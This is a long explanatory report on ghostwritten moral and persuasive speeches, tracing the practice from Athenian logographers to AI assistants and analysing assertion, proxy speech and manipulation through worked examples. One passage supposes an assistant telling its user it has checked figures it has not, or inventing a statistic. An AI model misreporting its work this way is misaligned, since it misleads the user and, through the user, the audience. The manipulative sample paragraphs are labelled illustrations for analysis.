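# Ghostwriting Moral and Persuasive Speech That Another Person Delivers

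## Speeches written by one person and delivered by another

A ghostwritten speech is one that one person writes and another delivers under their own name. Examples include campaign addresses, pleas in court, sermons and eulogies, in which the speaker tells an audience what is true or right, or asks it to act. The ghostwriter has usually been an aide, a hired professional or a friend who writes well. Since about 2022, it has often been an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which drafts or edits text on request. Both clergy and politicians now use AI assistants in this way.

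### One request, from prompt to delivery

In January 2023 Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, had OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, write his remarks promoting a bill to set up a joint artificial intelligence center with Israel. He asked it for 100 words that he could read on the House floor, according to *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press report that his office republished. He also told it to assume the role of a congressman, according to *US Politician Has ChatGPT Write His Speech* (2023), another article on his office's website.

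He refined the prompt several times before he had a text he was willing to read. It was two paragraphs long and written in the voice of a legislator, with sentences that began "We must collaborate with international partners". On January 25 he read it to the House. About a dozen colleagues were present, and he bet afterwards that none of them had known a computer wrote it. He then told the press and posted a screenshot of his prompt, saying that one of his aims was to start a debate about AI. His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech read in Congress.

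ChatGPT was the ghostwriter, and Auchincloss was the speaker, the person who delivers the words to an audience under their own name. He was also the assistant's user, as speakers usually are, although an aide may do the typing. The members on the floor were the audience. They had no part in the exchange that produced the speech, and they could question or answer only Auchincloss. ChatGPT had no contact with the House. It had his description of the occasion but no information about whether he would read the text, cut it or throw it away. Disclosure, which means telling the audience that someone else or an AI wrote all or part of a speech, came after the speech in this case.

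### Athenian speechwriters

The practice of delivering a speech written by someone else is some twenty-four centuries old. According to the Center for Hellenic Studies' summary of *Genos Dikanikon*, Victor Bers's book on Athenian court speech, Athenians expected the parties to a lawsuit to speak for themselves, but a litigant could memorize a speech that someone else had written. These speechwriters were called logographers. Antiphon, who lived in the fifth century BCE, is the earliest known by name, according to *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora*. About a hundred Athenian court speeches survive, and *Tradition and Originality* (Whitehead, 2003) attributes most of them to logographers and only some, in whole or part, to the litigants themselves.

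Lysias became the most prolific of these speechwriters. He was a resident alien from a rich family, and he lost much of his property under the Thirty Tyrants, the oligarchy that ruled Athens until 403 BCE. Scholars generally believe that he then took up speechwriting to repair his finances. *Lysias in Athens*, a scholarly chapter on his reputation, reports that one ancient count credited him with 425 speeches, of which the critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus accepted 233 as genuine. Modern editions print 34 or 35. Lysias very probably delivered his own speech against Eratosthenes, over the killing of his brother, but the text from another of his cases refers to him in the third person, which indicates that somebody else spoke for him.

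Scholars dispute how much of any given speech Lysias wrote. The classicist Kenneth Dover argued in 1968 that little can be said with confidence about who wrote what, and he treated the logographer as a consultant to the litigant. *Lysias in Athens* reports that this view met resistance and objects that the Greek word for logographer means someone who writes the speech.

No solid evidence of logographers' fees survives, but Bers, in *Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers*, thinks it almost certain that the better ones charged more than poor citizens could or would pay. Logographers also drew criticism. Antiphon's accusers brought up at his trial that he had made money writing for other people's lawsuits. He replied that a man with his skill was worth a great deal in a democracy and nothing in an oligarchy, so he had no motive to help overthrow a democracy. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates is usually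 hostile to speechwriters for hire. His complaint, according to CriticaLink's entry *logographer*, is that they care about persuading and have no commitment to the truth.

### The Book of Homilies

In sixteenth-century England, the state supplied sermons and ordered the clergy to read them aloud. Thomas Cranmer, archbishop of Canterbury, began work on a set of official sermons as early as 1539, apparently with collaborators. Twelve were printed on July 31, 1547, as *Certayne sermons, or homilies*. *A Brief History of the Homilies* (Lancashire, 1994) quotes the royal order in the book's preface, which required every parson, vicar and curate to read the homilies to his parishioners on Sundays, in sequence, and to start again when he reached the end. He could skip a homily only if there was a sermon that Sunday, and then he had to read it the following week. In September 1548 the king forbade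 all sermons except the ones in the book.

The Crown wanted uniform doctrine and doubted the clergy's abilities. Elizabeth I, who restored the homilies in 1559 after her Catholic sister's reign, told her archbishops that England needed only three or four original preachers. Many clergy were content not to write their own sermons. Lancashire says this was because an original sermon could bring trouble from the parish or the authorities, and because many priests had little skill in writing.

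Delivery was a weak point from the beginning. The preacher Hugh Latimer complained before the king in 1549 that a bad priest reading a homily would "hack it and chop it" until nobody understood a word. Elizabeth's injunctions required poor readers to go over the text once or twice beforehand. In 1572 the Puritans asked Parliament to remove the homilies and appoint a learned preacher to every congregation.

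The title page identified the homilies as texts the king had appointed for reading in church, so a vicar who read one was not passing it off as his own. Society accepted, with some grumbling, that a man in a pulpit could deliver moral instruction he had not written when its source was public. The American presidency developed the opposite custom, in which the writer of a speech was not publicly acknowledged.

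### The presidential speechwriter

American presidents have had help with their speeches and addresses since George Washington. Madison, Hamilton and Jay all contributed to his Farewell Address. The closing paragraph of Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural, with its "mystic chords of memory", began as a suggestion from William Seward, which Lincoln improved. *Ghosts In The White House*, an essay published in *American Heritage* magazine during Eisenhower's presidency, describes these cases and many more.

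Speechwriting became a full-time White House job in 1921, when Warren Harding hired the journalist Judson Welliver as "literary clerk". Phelps and Pace, in *Judson Churchill Welliver, Wordsmith*, credit him with the precedent that speechwriters "should be heard but not seen", so that the president appears to be the source of his own eloquence. That precedent also explains Welliver's obscurity. He stayed on under Calvin Coolidge, and people still disagreed in the 1980s about how much he had contributed. The columnist William Safire credited him with Coolidge's reputation as a speaker, but the director of the Coolidge foundation wrote in to say that Welliver might have looked up some facts. Coolidge himself asked an editor who was about to collect his speeches to remove a talk on music, which he called "pretty good, but it isn't mine", because he had prepared it with help from a member of the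 Boston Symphony Orchestra.

Franklin Roosevelt had a staff of speechwriters. His speeches often went through twelve or thirteen drafts, and an important one could take ten days. Samuel Rosenman, his chief speechwriter, said the speeches "were always Roosevelt's" whoever had worked on them, because they expressed the president's convictions and he did the final polishing himself. By the end of the century, speechwriting was largely imitation. Michael Waldman, Bill Clinton's chief speechwriter, carried a tape recorder to capture the president's natural phrases. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *The wordsmith behind Clinton's TelePrompTer*, that he had failed if anyone said a speech sounded like Michael Waldman.

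Speechwriters have since become less anonymous. In *Speechwriting*, Dziak (2024) names Ted Sorensen, who wrote for John F. Kennedy, as one of the first to become widely famous for the work, and says the White House team usually has a chief and seven or eight assistants. Audiences know that speechwriters exist. The American Heritage essayist had already heard viewers of Eisenhower's broadcasts mutter, "I wonder who concocted that one". The essayist granted that busy leaders need the help but still preferred a president whose words were all his own.

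### What an assistant changes

The most obvious difference between an AI assistant and earlier ghostwriters is price. A president has a team of eight or nine writers, and a rich Athenian could hire a good logographer, but an assistant is free or requires only a modest subscription. It is also faster than Roosevelt's writers, who needed days and sometimes a rushed, anxious night. An assistant writes a complete speech in seconds and revises it as soon as the user objects. The low price and speed together put a competent ghostwriter within reach of people who never had one, such as a daughter who must speak at a funeral on Thursday or a tenant who has no lawyer.

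The assistant also has no earlier career to look up and no conscience known to the audience. Roosevelt's speechwriters had well-known careers outside the White House. According to a Brookings piece on hiring speechwriters, Raymond Moley was a Columbia professor, Rosenman a New York judge, and Robert Sherwood a playwright with four Pulitzer Prizes. A listener who learned one of these names could find out what the man had done and stood for, and could suppose he would refuse to write some things. What an assistant will write depends on how its developer trained it and on rules that few listeners have read.

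A single AI model can write in the same hour for any number of people who have never met, including both sides of one debate. By contrast, Waldman wrote or edited nearly 2,000 speeches for one president, and Welliver served two, taking pride in making each sound like himself. The nearest thing to a precedent for one source supplying so many speakers is the Book of Homilies. But its homilies were word for word the same in every parish, and everyone could know where they came from. An assistant's drafts differ from one speaker to the next, and the delivery may not reveal that they came from the same source.

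### Degrees of help

"Written by AI" can describe very different amounts of assistance, as "written by Lysias" once could. Bers describes a continuum in Athenian speech and warns against a simple division between professional and amateur. At one end, a client bought a complete speech and some coaching in how to deliver it. Further down was the man who could afford only a sketch and a few finished paragraphs, and at the other end was the man who simply stood up and talked. Five degrees of assistance are enough for this report.

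| Degree of help | What the ghostwriter supplies | What the speaker still does | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Facts, sources, quotations | Decides what to claim and writes it | Welliver's work for Coolidge, as Coolidge's defenders describe it |
| Outline | The points and their order | Writes the sentences | The plan for President Garfield's inaugural that his political agent drew up and Garfield recast, in American Heritage's account |
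| Editing | Changes to a text that already exists | Accepts or rejects them | Daniel Webster's cutting of Roman heroes from President Harrison's inaugural |
| Full draft | The whole text | Commissions, checks, alters and adopts it | Auchincloss's speech to the House |
| Text delivered unread | Any or all of the words | Reads them out | Bill Oliver's speech in New Brunswick |

In November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech Burnham was about to give to the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked how to make it "a little more emotive", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. Downing Street's defense rested entirely on how much of the writing was Burnham's own. A spokesperson said that he writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished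 draft, according to AFP's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026).

The last row of the table concerns the speaker's conduct, while the others concern how much text the ghostwriter supplied. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the New Brunswick legislature, was explaining the dangers of creating advocacy offices when he read out an AI assistant's note to its user, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", and carried on. Beschizza (2026) quotes the passage in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*. CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) reports that Oliver later confirmed using AI to prepare the speech. Judging by the note, the request was for editing, a modest degree of help. Yet he seems not to have read the result through beforehand,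 which was the least that Elizabeth's injunctions of 1559 required of poor readers.

### Four open questions

If a speech manipulates its listeners by bypassing or subverting their reasoning, someone should answer for it, whether the speaker who delivered it, the assistant that composed it or the developer that built the assistant. A second question is what the audience is owed, including disclosure, and whether a congregation is owed more than a jury or a party conference. Both questions depend partly on how strongly AI-written words move people and how much a human speaker adds to them. Developers must also decide what policies to set for words that will reach an audience only through a person who has chosen to speak them.

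## Who makes the claims in a ghostwritten speech

The word "speaker" usually covers three roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) named in *Forms of Talk*. The animator is the person whose voice the audience hears. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In most conversation one person fills all three roles, but different people can easily fill them. A simultaneous interpreter, for example, is the animator of words that commit the original speaker, and Goffman observed that someone else often wrote the speech. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the political example of a press secretary who delivers a speechwriter's words, for which the head of state is responsible.

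In a ghostwritten speech as a whole, the speaker is the animator and principal, and the ghostwriter is the author, but this division doesn't hold for every line. Suppose a daughter has an assistant write a eulogy for her mother from a page of notes. The daughter is the animator throughout, but the author and principal vary from line to line.

| Line | Who chose the words | Whose position they establish |
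|---|---|---|
| "My mother taught in this town for thirty-one years." | The assistant, from the notes | The daughter's |
| "She used to say that a closed door was only a suggestion." | The mother, if the notes are accurate | The mother's; the daughter vouches only that her mother said it |
| "I was angry with her for years, and I am not any more." | The assistant | The daughter's, and only she knows whether it is true |
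| "On behalf of the family, thank you for coming." | The assistant, following custom | The family's, if they let her speak for them |
| "She would have hated these flowers." | The daughter, at the lectern | The daughter's |

The line about anger is awkward because, if the notes mentioned no anger, the assistant made it up. The daughter takes responsibility for the claim by saying it, so a cousin who doubted it afterwards would have to ask her.

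### Assertion and speaking for someone else

Philosophers explain the principal's commitment through the idea of assertion, which means putting something forward as true. Kirk Ludwig writes in *Proxy Assertion* that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it and entitles her hearers to rely on it. They can hold her accountable if she does not believe it. Belief is therefore the sincerity condition of assertion, meaning that a person can assert something without believing it, but only insincerely.

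The philosopher G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. This puzzle shows how closely assertion and belief are tied. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, contrast it with a pupil who reads a sentence off a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. She makes sense because reading aloud requires her only to say what is on the page.

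People can also assert things through others. In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, and Obama denied it through his spokesman, Kevin Lewis. In Ludwig's account of this practice, called proxy assertion, Lewis produced the words but Obama made the denial. If Obama had known it was false, he would have been the liar. A spokesperson doesn't have to believe the message, only that she is delivering what the person she represents wants to say.

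Ludwig sets two conditions for this to work. The person represented must have authorized the spokesperson, and the audience must understand how spokespeople work and know that this one has the authority. Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, accepts the need for authority but denies that the audience has to recognize it. She imagines a police chief in a deeply sexist town who appoints a woman as the department's spokesperson, and the townspeople refuse to listen to her. Lackey holds that the woman still speaks for the department because the chief had the power to appoint her. Ludwig replies that the wider community still accepts the legal system that gave the chief this power.

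Lackey also distinguishes a bad spokesperson from a rogue one. If a tobacco company's spokesperson wasn't paying attention at board meetings and so tells reporters that smoking causes emphysema, the company has made that claim and will have to retract it. If she says the same thing to expose the company, the claim is hers alone.

Ludwig likens a spokesperson who picks her own words to a ghostwriter, since both put another person's views into sentences that person did not compose. But they differ in who delivers the words. Lewis, speaking for Obama, said "neither Barack Obama nor any White House official". If he had said "neither I", reporters would have thought he meant himself. When a speaker delivers a ghostwritten "I", the word refers to the speaker. The speaker is then asserting the claims directly, as in ordinary speech, and is committed to them whether or not the audience has heard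 of the ghostwriter.

This also leaves the speaker with fewer excuses. On Ludwig's account, a politician may disavow anything a spokesperson says that goes beyond the instructions the spokesperson was given. But a politician who reads out a bad sentence herself can only retract it or explain how it got into the text. She cannot deny having said it.

### The argument that a ghostwriter cannot lie

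These ideas support an argument that a ghostwriter cannot lie in a speech, however false the speech is:

1. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false.
2. To assert something is to put it forward as true on one's own behalf, so that others can hold one to account for it.
3. When a ghostwriter hands over a draft, both parties know that its sentences are for the speaker to use and do not report the ghostwriter's views.
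4. When the speaker delivers the draft, the ghostwriter says nothing to the audience.
5. So the ghostwriter asserts the claims in the speech to nobody, and cannot lie by writing them.

Lackey added the phrase "on one's own behalf" to her definition of individual assertion to exclude what spokespeople do. The claim about the handover describes a performative assertion, a statement that both parties know is not the view of the one who produces it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes sincere from performative assertions in its rules on honesty. When ChatGPT wrote "We must collaborate with international partners" for Jake Auchincloss, he did not think ChatGPT was reporting a conviction of its own about foreign policy.

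The claim about delivery fits what speechwriters say about their work. In *Ghosting Politics*, Michael Richardson (2017) recalls writing for Jack Layton, the leader of Canada's New Democratic Party: "Sometimes Jack spoke the words I wrote, sometimes he didn't." Layton made no claims to the public with the lines he left out.

The step about the handover is the weakest, because a draft gives the speaker information as well as wording. Suppose an assistant writes "Burglaries in this county fell by 12 percent last year" into a candidate's speech. The candidate knows that the assistant has no feelings about the county, but will probably trust it to have supplied a real figure. If a human aide had invented the figure, the aide would have lied to the candidate, even though only the candidate spoke to the voters. Anything a ghostwriter tells the speaker about the draft, such as that the figures are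 right, is also a claim made to the speaker. The argument therefore works well for opinions, feelings and exhortation, but much less well for facts that the speaker has left to the ghostwriter.

### The audience was not party to the understanding

The main objection is that only the ghostwriter and the speaker share the understanding that makes a draft performative. A theater audience knows that the actor playing Macbeth has killed nobody, but the audience for a speech hears someone say "I believe" and takes it as a sincere assertion.

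Ghostwriters have often worked to make a speech seem like the speaker's own. Bruss (2011), in *Ghosting Authenticity*, cites the view that Lysias's lifelike portrayals of his Athenian clients helped hide that he had written their speeches. She also interviewed Alan Perlman, who wrote for executives at General Motors in the 1980s. Perlman recalled that people saw the chairman, Roger Smith, as "somebody who's really intellectually with-it, and I helped produce that".

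Perlman's remark strengthens the objection. Listeners could conclude that Smith was clever without his ever claiming to be. If they overrated him because they thought the words were his, they came away with a false belief, even if every sentence was true and Smith believed all of it. Whether a speech deceives its audience about the speaker in this way depends on who they assume wrote it. The television viewers who wondered aloud who had concocted Eisenhower's lines were not deceived about their authorship, because they already assumed the lines were someone else's.

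The objection shows that someone may be deceiving the audience. It does not show that the ghostwriter is lying, because a person can deceive without asserting anything, as a homeowner does by leaving the lights on so that burglars will think someone is in. If the speaker disbelieves the text, the speaker is the one lying, but a ghostwriter who knows this is helping with the deception and may deserve blame for contributing to the lie.

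A speaker who delivers a ghostwritten speech talks on their own behalf, so the ghostwriter does not assert things through them. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) discusses a contrasting example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the store for flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. When a strategist feeds falsehoods to a trusting candidate, the strategist deceives the voters, but the candidate still makes the false assertions, in good faith and not as the strategist's spokesperson.

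### Whether a language model can assert anything

A human ghostwriter can assert things but isn't doing so in the draft. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI language model can assert anything at all.

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for thinking that chatbots might make assertions. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Users treat some outputs as statements of fact and others as fiction, which is why a false sentence bothers them in an answer but not in a short story. Chatbots also defend, explain and retract their claims much as people do. Critics argue that chatbots do not understand their sentences, have no beliefs or intentions, do not track what their hearers think, and are not subject to the norms that govern assertion.

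Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker can make assertions only if its hearers can penalize it, and that language models fail this test. Williams and Bayne quote their comparison with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users have pressed a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility is not bad for it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that sentences get their literal meaning from intentions that models lack. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the outputs can be true or false, without assuming that a chatbot performs any speech act. Williams and Bayne take a middle position with "proto-assertion", a borderline category based on how assertion develops. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion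 in the Age of AI*, holds that models assert in some senses of the word but not others.

Zheng and colleagues tested how models handle the concept by giving twelve of them sentences of Moore's kind, built from 200 propositions, and asking whether the person uttering them made sense. Changing the scene from an assertion to reading a worksheet aloud raised the share of yes answers by 40 percentage points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned first, so the models can evidently tell asserting from reciting. But their judgments about what a speaker must be thinking did not match what they would say in the same situation, and their written reasoning relied on remembered rules about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned it "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". This gives some support to the critics who doubt that models grasp the norms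 of assertion.

Whether an assistant can assert anything makes no difference to who makes the claims in a speech. If a human ghostwriter, who can assert things, asserts nothing in a draft, then neither does an assistant. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the model's output has no meaning, the congressman who reads it to the House means something by it. Williams and Bayne raise a difficulty for treating chatbots as proxies, which is that ordinary chatbot conversations lack the clear principal that proxy assertion normally has. Ghostwriting avoids this difficulty because the person who delivers the speech is the principal.

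The dispute does matter for what the assistant tells its user about the draft. If it writes "I have checked these figures" when it has not, whether it has lied depends on whether it can make assertions. Many philosophers would attribute such a statement to the company that owns the system. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this leaves a gap, because a speaker's commitments are owed by one party to the conversation to another.

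### A speaker who has not read the text

Bill Oliver, the New Brunswick legislator who read out an assistant's note to its user, was the principal of what he said about advocacy offices, because his colleagues had every reason to think he was speaking for himself. The pupil with the worksheet is in a different position, because her classmates know the teacher told her to read the sentence. Parishioners in Tudor England likewise knew that a vicar reading from the Book of Homilies was reading the king's text.

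He could take on that commitment without knowing its details. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) similarly says that people who join an organization can accept its structure as one accepts a contract without reading the fine print. Sincerity is harder to achieve. A speaker who first encounters a claim while delivering it may have no belief about it either way. He is not lying, since he does not think the claim is false, but he still represents himself as believing something he has never considered.

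The note introducing a "more natural" version of a passage is a different case. Oliver was only its animator, because nobody in the chamber could have thought he was claiming that the version was more natural. If assistants can assert anything, the assistant was asserting this, and the note reached the legislature by accident.

### Keating, Watson and the Redfern speech

On December 10, 1992, at Redfern Park in Sydney, Paul Keating became the first sitting Australian prime minister to take responsibility for the violent dispossession of the country's Indigenous peoples. Richardson describes how Keating and his speechwriter, Don Watson, later fell out over who could claim the speech. Watson wrote in a 2002 memoir that Keating read the text over breakfast and delivered it without changing a word. Keating answered in a 2010 newspaper article that Watson could not claim the "sentiments and guidance"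 behind the speeches as his own.

Goffman's definition of an author helps explain why Keating and Watson could not settle their quarrel. His author selects both the sentiments and the words, and here different people may have chosen each. Keating's claim is to the sentiments, and Watson has the better claim to the words. Tom Clark, a literary scholar and former speechwriter whom Richardson cites, says the quarrel is about who crafted the wording. Both men could be right, though their recollections are weak evidence of where the ideas came from. A user who asks an assistant for "a moving speech about reconciliation" has less to claim than Keating did, because the assistant may supply the sentiments as well as the words.

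Neither man disputes that Keating was the principal. Watson wrote that speechwriters write speeches "but politicians own them". When Keating delivered one of the best-known lines, "We committed the murders", he was speaking as prime minister on behalf of non-Indigenous Australians, not confessing to murders of his own. Goffman described this kind of case when he said that a principal acts in some social capacity and often speaks as "we". On Lackey's account, a spokesperson commits a group only on matters within the spokesperson's authority, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a prime minister's authority extends to confessing for most of the population. Whoever wrote the line, an Australian who objected to the confession would have had to raise the objection with Keating.

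### The statement in Christopher Pelkey's name

At a 2025 sentencing in Arizona, an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey addressed the man who had killed him and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was the author of the words, and a computer-generated face and voice served as the animator. It is much less clear who the principal was.

Pelkey's death does not by itself rule him out as the one making the claims. Ludwig points out that a person may be asleep, unconscious or dead when his spokesperson speaks. But Pelkey could not have authorized this message. Ludwig's nearest comparison is a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we do not say that the child buys and sells, because the child authorized nothing. By the same reasoning, Wales wrote in her brother's name, but he asserted nothing.

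Lackey's view is slightly more permissive. She suggests that parents may have authority to assert things on behalf of their very young children, even in a society that denies them that authority. This is hard to extend to a bereaved sister who declares forgiveness on another person's behalf, because to forgive is to change one's own attitude toward a wrongdoer, and no relative has the authority to do that for someone else.

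Wales was most plausibly making her own claim about what her brother would have said, and presenting it as a performance. The likeness told the court at the outset that AI had produced it, so the audience shared an understanding usually kept between ghostwriter and speaker. If she was wrong about her brother, the court could have asked only her about it.

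## Persuasion, deception and manipulation in a speech text

A speaker can wrong an audience without saying anything false, by choosing true facts that mislead or by frightening people about something that has little to do with the decision they face. Distinguishing four ways of influencing people makes such a speech easier to judge.

Rational persuasion means offering people honest reasons and letting them weigh those reasons. Coercion changes their options instead. A foreman who says he will fire anyone who votes for the union changes what happens to workers who vote for it, but not their opinion of the union. Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief to which the hearer has not consented. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March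 2026) quotes Joseph Raz's view that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Deception and manipulation overlap, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both but notes that researchers disagree about how to tell them apart.

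### Four accounts of manipulation

Noggle's survey begins with an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya a convincing reason to do what he wants. He might then charm her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, play on her fears or threaten to sulk. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, and an account of manipulation should explain why without also covering innocent ways of influencing people.

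The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. By that standard, none of Irving's methods is manipulation, because Tonya is still deliberating when he uses them. If the account covers every non-rational influence, it counts too many things as manipulation. Few people would call someone a manipulator for appealing to the Golden Rule, which involves asking another person to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. Nor would many say it of an applicant who dresses up for an interview, even though his clothes give no evidence of what he is usually like.

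Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition works well for gaslighting and framing tricks. The best counterexample is the guilt trip, which is hard for its target to miss. Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the intention plain. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* likewise calls the covertness requirement too strict. Political speeches pose the same problem, since people at a rally know that the candidate is trying to influence them.

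On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) held that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals that they can fall short of. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if a person dwells too much on something of little relevance. Shakespeare's Iago produces all these faults in Othello. But nagging and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve trickery, since someone who gives in may correctly judge that the other person will sulk otherwise.

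The pressure account of manipulation covers cases like one described by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, so this is not coercion, but saying no is awkward. Iago is a counterexample because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

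Manipulation can be defined as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle's more recent answer is that both induce mistakes. The target of trickery adopts a faulty state of mind, and the target of pressure gives in against his own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work and that cases only resemble one another to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill advises that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. Her advice suits speeches because listeners can usually point to the line they object to.

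The trickery account is the most useful of the four for a text delivered once to a crowd, because the speaker has few ways to nag or sulk but can easily mislead people or direct their feelings at the wrong thing.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified, though getting the answer honestly would have been better. But *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that even manipulation for a good cause, such as healthier behavior or better learning, is still an ethical problem if it bypasses reasoning or consent.

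### When an emotional appeal is fair

An old tradition in the study of argument treats appeals to pity or fear as fallacious in themselves. According to *Emotional Arguments Ancient and Contemporary Views* (2010), this view rests on the conviction that emotions distract people from assessing evidence dispassionately. If the view were right, nearly every eulogy and most good political speeches would be suspect.

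In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, Dow (2019) argues that persuaders should give people grounds that help to justify what they come to believe, but need not be dispassionate about it. This tradition treats those two claims as incompatible. His main example is Sojourner Truth's speech to a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. She said she had plowed, reaped and chopped as much as any man. If a man's intellect was a quart and a woman's a pint, she asked, "why can't she have her little pint full?" The speech invites admiration for women's work, indignation at their treatment and some ridicule of their opponents. Dow thinks it would be absurd to fault her for that. He adds that a ban on emotion would give still more weight to white middle-class men, whose style of speaking is more often dispassionate.

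Aristotle seems at first to both condemn and endorse appeals to emotion. In the *Rhetoric* he criticizes earlier writers for teaching speakers to arouse pity and anger "outside the subject", a legal term in Athens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* connects this with his complaint about jurors who surrender to one side without really judging. Yet he also lists the listeners' emotions among the three means of persuasion, alongside the speaker's character and the argument. Dow (2007), in *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that the criticism was aimed at set-piece devices that do not depend on the facts of the case. Parading a defendant's weeping children before the jury, which Socrates refuses to do in Plato's *Apology*, looks like such a device because it works equally well for guilty and innocent defendants.

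Aristotle's method depends on the facts. He says that to make an audience angry, a speaker has to know what state angry people are in, whom they get angry at and on what grounds. A prosecutor who wants the jury to be angry with an embezzler must therefore present him as having done something worth being angry about. In Dow's reading, the anger is a conclusion that the jurors draw from the evidence and then use as a premise in reaching their verdict. If the evidence is good, the anger is justified and helps to justify the verdict. Scholars still dispute whether Aristotle required every means of persuasion to supply good grounds in this way, or allowed emotion as a support for the arguments.

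This account suggests two tests for any emotional passage. The emotion should fit the facts, in kind and in strength, and it should bear on the decision the audience has to make. Truth's speech passes both, because women were treated unjustly and the injustice was a reason to give them the vote. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs also passes both, even if it tells smokers nothing new. The weeping children pass the first test, since their father's conviction would be terrible for them, but fail the second, because their distress has no bearing on whether he is guilty.

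The test is less decisive when people disagree about the facts or about what matters. Someone who thinks a policy is dangerous will consider more fear fitting than someone who thinks it is safe. The test works best on emotions that the speaker's own side would admit are irrelevant.

A sentence's pleasing rhythm is no evidence that it is true, so the Stoics argued that persuasive speech should be plain. Dow (2023), in *Aesthetic Austerity in Persuasion*, considers this argument fundamentally sound but acknowledges the objection that the rule is implausible and impractical. A ghostwriter who followed it would write eulogies that few people would want.

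### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose a county health board wants to close a small hospital's emergency room between midnight and seven. About 2,000 patients came during those hours last year, and doctors judged that 38 of them needed treatment within half an hour. The next hospital is forty minutes away. The board would spend the savings on two more ambulance crews, which would cut the average wait from nineteen minutes to eleven. Residents will vote on the plan, and one who opposes it asks an assistant for a paragraph to read aloud at a public meeting.

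The first version is accurate and moving:

> Last year thirty-eight people came through those doors at night with half an hour or less to spare. One was a four-year-old boy who could not breathe. He is here this evening. The board will pay for two more ambulance crews, and they will reach most of us sooner. But the next hospital is forty minutes away, and his doctor does not know whether a crew could have kept him alive that long.

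The second misleads by selection:

> Last year two thousand people came through those doors at night. If this plan passes, they will find the doors locked, and the next hospital is forty minutes away. One of the two thousand was a four-year-old boy who could not breathe. Ask his mother what she thinks of the board's savings.

The third is for a meeting at a retirement home. A resident, Arthur Hale, fell in his flat last winter and lay on the floor for two days before anyone found him. Everyone at the home knows this and knows that the emergency room was open the whole time. The speaker has told the assistant how frightened they have been since.

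> You all knew Arthur Hale. You know how long he lay on that floor. Some of you have told me you lie awake now, listening for your neighbors. Remember that when they ask you to let them lock those doors at midnight.

The accounts of manipulation give different verdicts on the three versions.

| Account | Accurate and moving | Misleading by selection | Exploiting a fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
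| Any non-rational influence | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if the omissions are hard to discover | Not manipulative, if listeners notice the appeal to fear |
| Trickery | Not manipulative | Manipulative, because of a false belief | Manipulative, because of a misplaced fear |
| Pressure | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Doubtful, since the speaker imposes no cost on anyone |

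Both forms of the bypassing account fail here, since neither can separate the first version from the other two. The trickery account can.

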